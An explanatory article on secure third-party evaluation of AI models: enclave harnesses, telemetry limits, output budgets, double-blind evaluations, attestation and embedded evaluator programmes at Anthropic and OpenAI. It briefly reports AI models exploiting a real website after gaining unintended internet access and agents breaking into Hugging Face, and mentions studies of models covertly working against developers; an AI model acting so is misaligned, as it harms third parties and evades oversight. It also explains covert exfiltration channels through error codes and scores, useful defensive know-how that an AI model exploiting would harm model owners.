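The hospital's doctors need the model's answers, but many partners only need to know how well it performs. A buyer wants to compare it with its rivals, and a regulator wants to know whether it gives dangerous advice. The owner can let these partners submit a test and receive a score through an evaluation harness, which is software that feeds tasks to a model and returns results under fixed rules. This is a form of structured access, which gives outsiders controlled use of a model instead of a copy.

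Suppose a group of hospitals wants to try the 140 GB language model on 1,000 questions before buying it. The questions come from real cases, so the hospitals don't want the owner to read them. The owner doesn't want the hospitals to get the weights or a large collection of answers.

### One test from submission to log

The two sides first agree on the harness's code, the results it may release, and the telemetry, which is the operating data that goes back to the owner. The test then runs in a confidential virtual machine:

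1. The hospitals check the machine's attestation, then send in the 1,000 questions and the correct answers in encrypted form. The harness records a hash of the whole set, which would expose any later change to the questions.
2. The harness loads the model, deletes the key that decrypted it and closes all network connections. It runs each question with the agreed settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the tools the model may use.
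3. A grading program compares each answer with the correct one and marks it right or wrong.
4. A filter discards everything except the agreed result, which here is the percentage of right answers, rounded to 0.1%.
5. The harness signs a report that contains the score and the hashes of the model, the questions, the code and the settings. The hospitals receive the report, and the owner receives the telemetry.
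6. Both sides receive a log entry that shows who requested the test, who approved it and how much data left the machine. The harness then erases the questions and answers, and the machine shuts down.

The report has to cover the settings because they can change the score. OpenAI points out in its guidance on outside evaluations that the harness affects how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If the hospitals test one model with a medical search tool and its rival without one, they learn little about which model is better.

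The isolation in step 2 also needs checking, since OpenAI has described an outside cybersecurity test in which a misconfiguration gave its models internet access and one of them exploited a real website.

Grading is easy when each question has a few fixed answers. For longer answers, a second model can do the grading inside the enclave, but the hospitals then have to trust a grader whose work they can't see. A reasonable compromise is to release 20 answers that the harness picks at random. The hospitals' doctors can check those grades, and so few answers are of little use to an imitator.

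### Telemetry

The owner needs some telemetry to bill customers and notice faults. It should not let the owner read the hospitals' questions, or let anyone along the way learn about the model.

| Field | Usually safe to send? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks and tokens | Yes | Shows how much the partner used the model, but not for what |
| Model and software versions | Yes | The owner already knows them |
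| Error codes from a fixed list | Yes | Each code has an agreed meaning and no free text |
| Total running time, rounded | Yes | Too coarse to reveal individual tasks |
| Exact time for every token | No | May give hints about the architecture and the answers |
| Raw prompts | No | Contain patients' details and the test itself |
| Activations | No | Allow someone to reconstruct the prompt, and can help in working out weights |
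| Full output scores | No | Reveal most of the model's final layer |
| Crash dumps | No | Copy whatever was in memory, including weights, keys and prompts |

Error messages need particular care because programmers often include the input that caused the error. A message such as "could not read date of birth 3 May 1961" sends patient data to the owner, while a code such as "error 17" does not.

The hospitals will also want to read the telemetry before it leaves, to check that it contains nothing about their patients. They can't do that if the owner encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, so the telemetry must be readable by the hospitals and contain nothing secret about the model. A short list of fixed fields satisfies both sides.

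Even a field that seems safe can leak secrets if the harness sends it often enough. An error code with 256 possible values holds 8 bits, so a harness that sends one every second sends 691,200 bits a day. A malicious program could use those codes to smuggle out part of the model. Sending one code an hour cuts the total to 192 bits a day.

### The output budget

An owner can set an output budget, a limit on the total amount of information that leaves the machine. A result with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. A score rounded to 0.1% can take 1,001 values, from 0.0 to 100.0, so it carries at most

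$$\log_2 1001 \approx 9.97 \text{ bits}$$

The 140 GB of weights amount to 1.12 trillion bits. The table shows how many results it would take to carry them all out.

| What the partner receives | Most it can carry | Results needed to carry 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One score rounded to 0.1% | 10 bits | 112 billion scores |
| 10,000 pass or fail results | 10,000 bits | 112 million sets |
| 16-bit scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | 1.6 million bits per token | Scores for 700,000 tokens |

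These limits hold even if the partner cheats. The hospitals' grading program runs on the same machine as the weights, and a dishonest version could return the first ten bits of the weights disguised as a score of 43.7%. At ten tests a day, sending the whole model would take about 30 million years. If the harness released full output scores, a machine producing 100 tokens per second could send the model in under two hours. Genuine output scores carry less information, because they all come from the much shorter hidden state, but a cheating program would send pieces of the weights in their place.

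Smaller secrets can be leaked through fewer test results. The low-rank adapter for a single weight matrix in the earlier example is 131 kB, so 105 sets of 10,000 pass or fail results could leak it. The content key is only 256 bits long and would fit into 26 scores. A customer who already has the encrypted file on disk could then decrypt all 140 GB. The harness therefore has to delete the key before any of the partner's code runs. Running that code in a separate enclave that receives only the model's answers is safer still, though some tests need more than the answers.

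### What a bit count misses

The budget is a good measure of protection against weight theft but a poor measure of protection against imitation. Suppose the harness released 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so the answers would carry at most 83 million bits, or about 10 MB, which is less than 0.01% of the size of the weights. But 10,000 worked answers to difficult medical questions could make a valuable training set, while a crash dump of the same size might contain nothing an imitator could use.

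A partner normally learns very little about how to imitate a model from pass or fail results, because it already has the right answers and finds out only which ones the model got right. It can learn more if it can choose which answer is marked correct. To learn how the chest-scan model classifies a scan, a partner could submit the scan twice, once with "pneumonia" as the correct answer and once with "tuberculosis". If both fail and the only other diagnosis is "healthy", the model must have chosen "healthy". With 10,000 results, the partner could label at least 5,000 scans as the model would and train a surrogate on them.

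The owner can prevent this by requiring several hundred tasks in each test and releasing only the total. But a partner can still learn a single answer by comparing two totals. If the hospitals run the same 1,000 questions again after changing the correct answer to one of them, and the score rises from 43.7% to 43.8%, they know the model gave the new answer. In a test with 10,000 questions, each question is worth 0.01 percentage points, so rounding usually hides the change. The harness can also refuse tests that nearly repeat an earlier one, or add a little random noise to each score, as in differential privacy.

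These rules also make work harder for honest partners. A hospital that wants to know why the model failed on kidney patients may need to run a small test or see individual answers. The owner has to decide how far to trust each partner, because there is no formula for how much a set of answers would help a competitor.

### Hiding the test from the model's owner

Another reason evaluators often want to keep their tests secret is that a model may score well because the questions leaked into its training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an outside evaluation has to protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods neglect the evaluator's.

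*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside secure enclaves, so that auditors and users can verify the result without access to the model or to sensitive data. The scheme still depends on the companies that make the enclave hardware.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each side provided a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions, then submitted the code with rules on what it could read, who would get the results and when it could run. After both sides approved the code, it ran in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

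GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's test, so nothing in this trial was secret. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials with real secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues report that the evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI's test ran in a confidential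 virtual machine on Google's cloud, using Intel TDX and a single H100 GPU.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand, so AVERI received much more than a score. This makes no difference to the risk of weight theft, but an owner worried about imitation would have to limit the number of prompts or do the grading inside the enclave.

The code was harder to deal with than the data. Each side wants to audit the enclave's program first, but Google's program for running Gemini is itself confidential. OpenMined's solution is to let a party black out parts of its code while a tool checks that those parts call only functions from an approved list. Matrix addition, for example, is on the list because it can't send anything over a network. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the test, without learning how the model works.

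The researchers couldn't apply this check to all of Gemini's code, because some of it used Google's own functions instead of open-source ones, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. AVERI also had to rely on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system's builds.

Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google "cannot see" the evaluator's prompts. That claim is too strong. According to the technical paper, a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break the protection, but the TEE.fail attack on TDX needed no help from Intel. Google owns the servers and could in principle carry out such an attack itself. It is very unlikely to do so to read a set of safety prompts,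 and the arrangement is clearly better than sending them to Google in readable form.

Neither the 2024 trial nor the 2026 trials measured how much the enclave slowed the model, but both papers cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5%. A slowdown of that size hardly matters for evaluations. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle. Scale could be another, since models with trillions of parameters need many GPUs in several servers, and nobody has yet run a double-blind test on such a system.

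A double-blind test also doesn't stop an owner from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a laboratory that tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard before publishing the top score. A log that both sides hold would show every attempt.

### Proving a result to someone else

A regulator that wasn't involved in the test may still want proof of the result. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on Intel's TDX and an H100, that provides such proof for large language models. The system adds hashes of the data and model that the software read, and of the output it produced, to the usual measurement, and the hardware signs them all together.

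For the hospitals' test, the signed statement could show that a model with one hash scored 91.2% on a test set with another hash. Months later, the regulator can check the signature and compare the hashes with reference values from a party it trusts, without seeing the model or the questions. The system can also produce statements about training, fine-tuning, quantisation and chat sessions.

Large datasets such as The Pile, a collection of training text that takes up more than 800 GB, have to stay on a disk that the host controls. Training programs read the records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the records would differ for every order. PAL\*M instead hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that ignores order. In simplified form, if three records have the hashes 17, 42 and 58, the total is 117 in any order. If the host alters the second record,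 its hash changes, and so does the total.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. This appears to be on top of the enclave's own overhead, since their stated goal was to add little overhead to confidential computing. They also checked the protocol's security with a formal verification tool, assuming no physical attacks or side channels.

The signature shows only that the harness ran the test as described. A poor test, such as one with 1,000 easy questions, would produce an equally valid statement.

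### Are scores enough for an audit?

The title of Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, states the main objection to score-only access. A score shows how often a model failed on the questions it was asked, but reveals little about why it failed or what it would do in untested situations. For example, a score can easily miss a backdoor.

Many methods that could find such problems need access to the model's internals. Trask, Messing and colleagues list several for which evaluators often require, and receive, direct access to weights. Two of these are activation probing, which looks for signs of a particular concept in the numbers inside the model, and steering, which changes those numbers to see the effect on the model's behaviour.

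Testing a model doesn't reveal flaws in its developer's argument about the risks. In May 2026, the evaluation non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, the report relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and questions.

One reply to the objection is that how much a test can read and how much it can release are separate choices. The hospitals' program could examine every activation inside the enclave and still release only a 10-bit score, such as the percentage of answers in which a probe detected that the model was unsure of a diagnosis it presented as certain. The output budget would limit weight theft as much as before, provided the program can't reach the key.

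This works for a question that the evaluator can state in advance. But investigators often start with a vague suspicion, look at some results and then decide what to look at next. If each look requires new code and the approval of both sides, an investigation that would take an afternoon could take weeks. The evaluator's program would also depend on many details of the model's architecture, which the owner may want to hide. OpenMined is working on ways to hide them.

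Owners can also grant different degrees of access to different evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited reasoning. Such reasoning is valuable for distillation, so an owner must trust an evaluator greatly before sharing it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, draws on consultations with 39 experts about how to organise such access.

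### Evaluators inside the company

An owner can also keep the weights on its own machines and bring evaluators in to use the model there, read documents and talk to staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies have since started doing so, on quite different terms.

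Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content.

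The ban on architecture details shows the limits of contractual protection, since people remember a design they have studied, whereas an enclave can erase its memory after a test. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details, after an internal review, when they matter enough to the assessment. The six evaluators must also keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

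Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for this work itself and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. According to Clubic, Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be financially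 independent, which is hard to reconcile with the Accenture arrangement.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

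| Assessor | Scale | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses the staff it can interview and may withhold information |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
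| METR | Two assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | No length announced | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions, including of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If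 OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Critics argue that these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to interview employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks all four assessors are good choices, but agrees that it doesn't meet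 the pledge.

The critics are right about the pledge, though Slack is a difficult case. Internal messages would help an assessor find problems nobody thought to mention, but they probably also contain many of the design secrets a competitor would want. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a company can give broad access and still withhold its architecture.

Evaluators need time as well as access. METR and another safety group had six days on site, over three visits, to investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose summaries were often wrong or missed important details. With four months, Apollo should be able to work much more carefully.

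Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An assessor who can interview only approved staff would struggle to check this.
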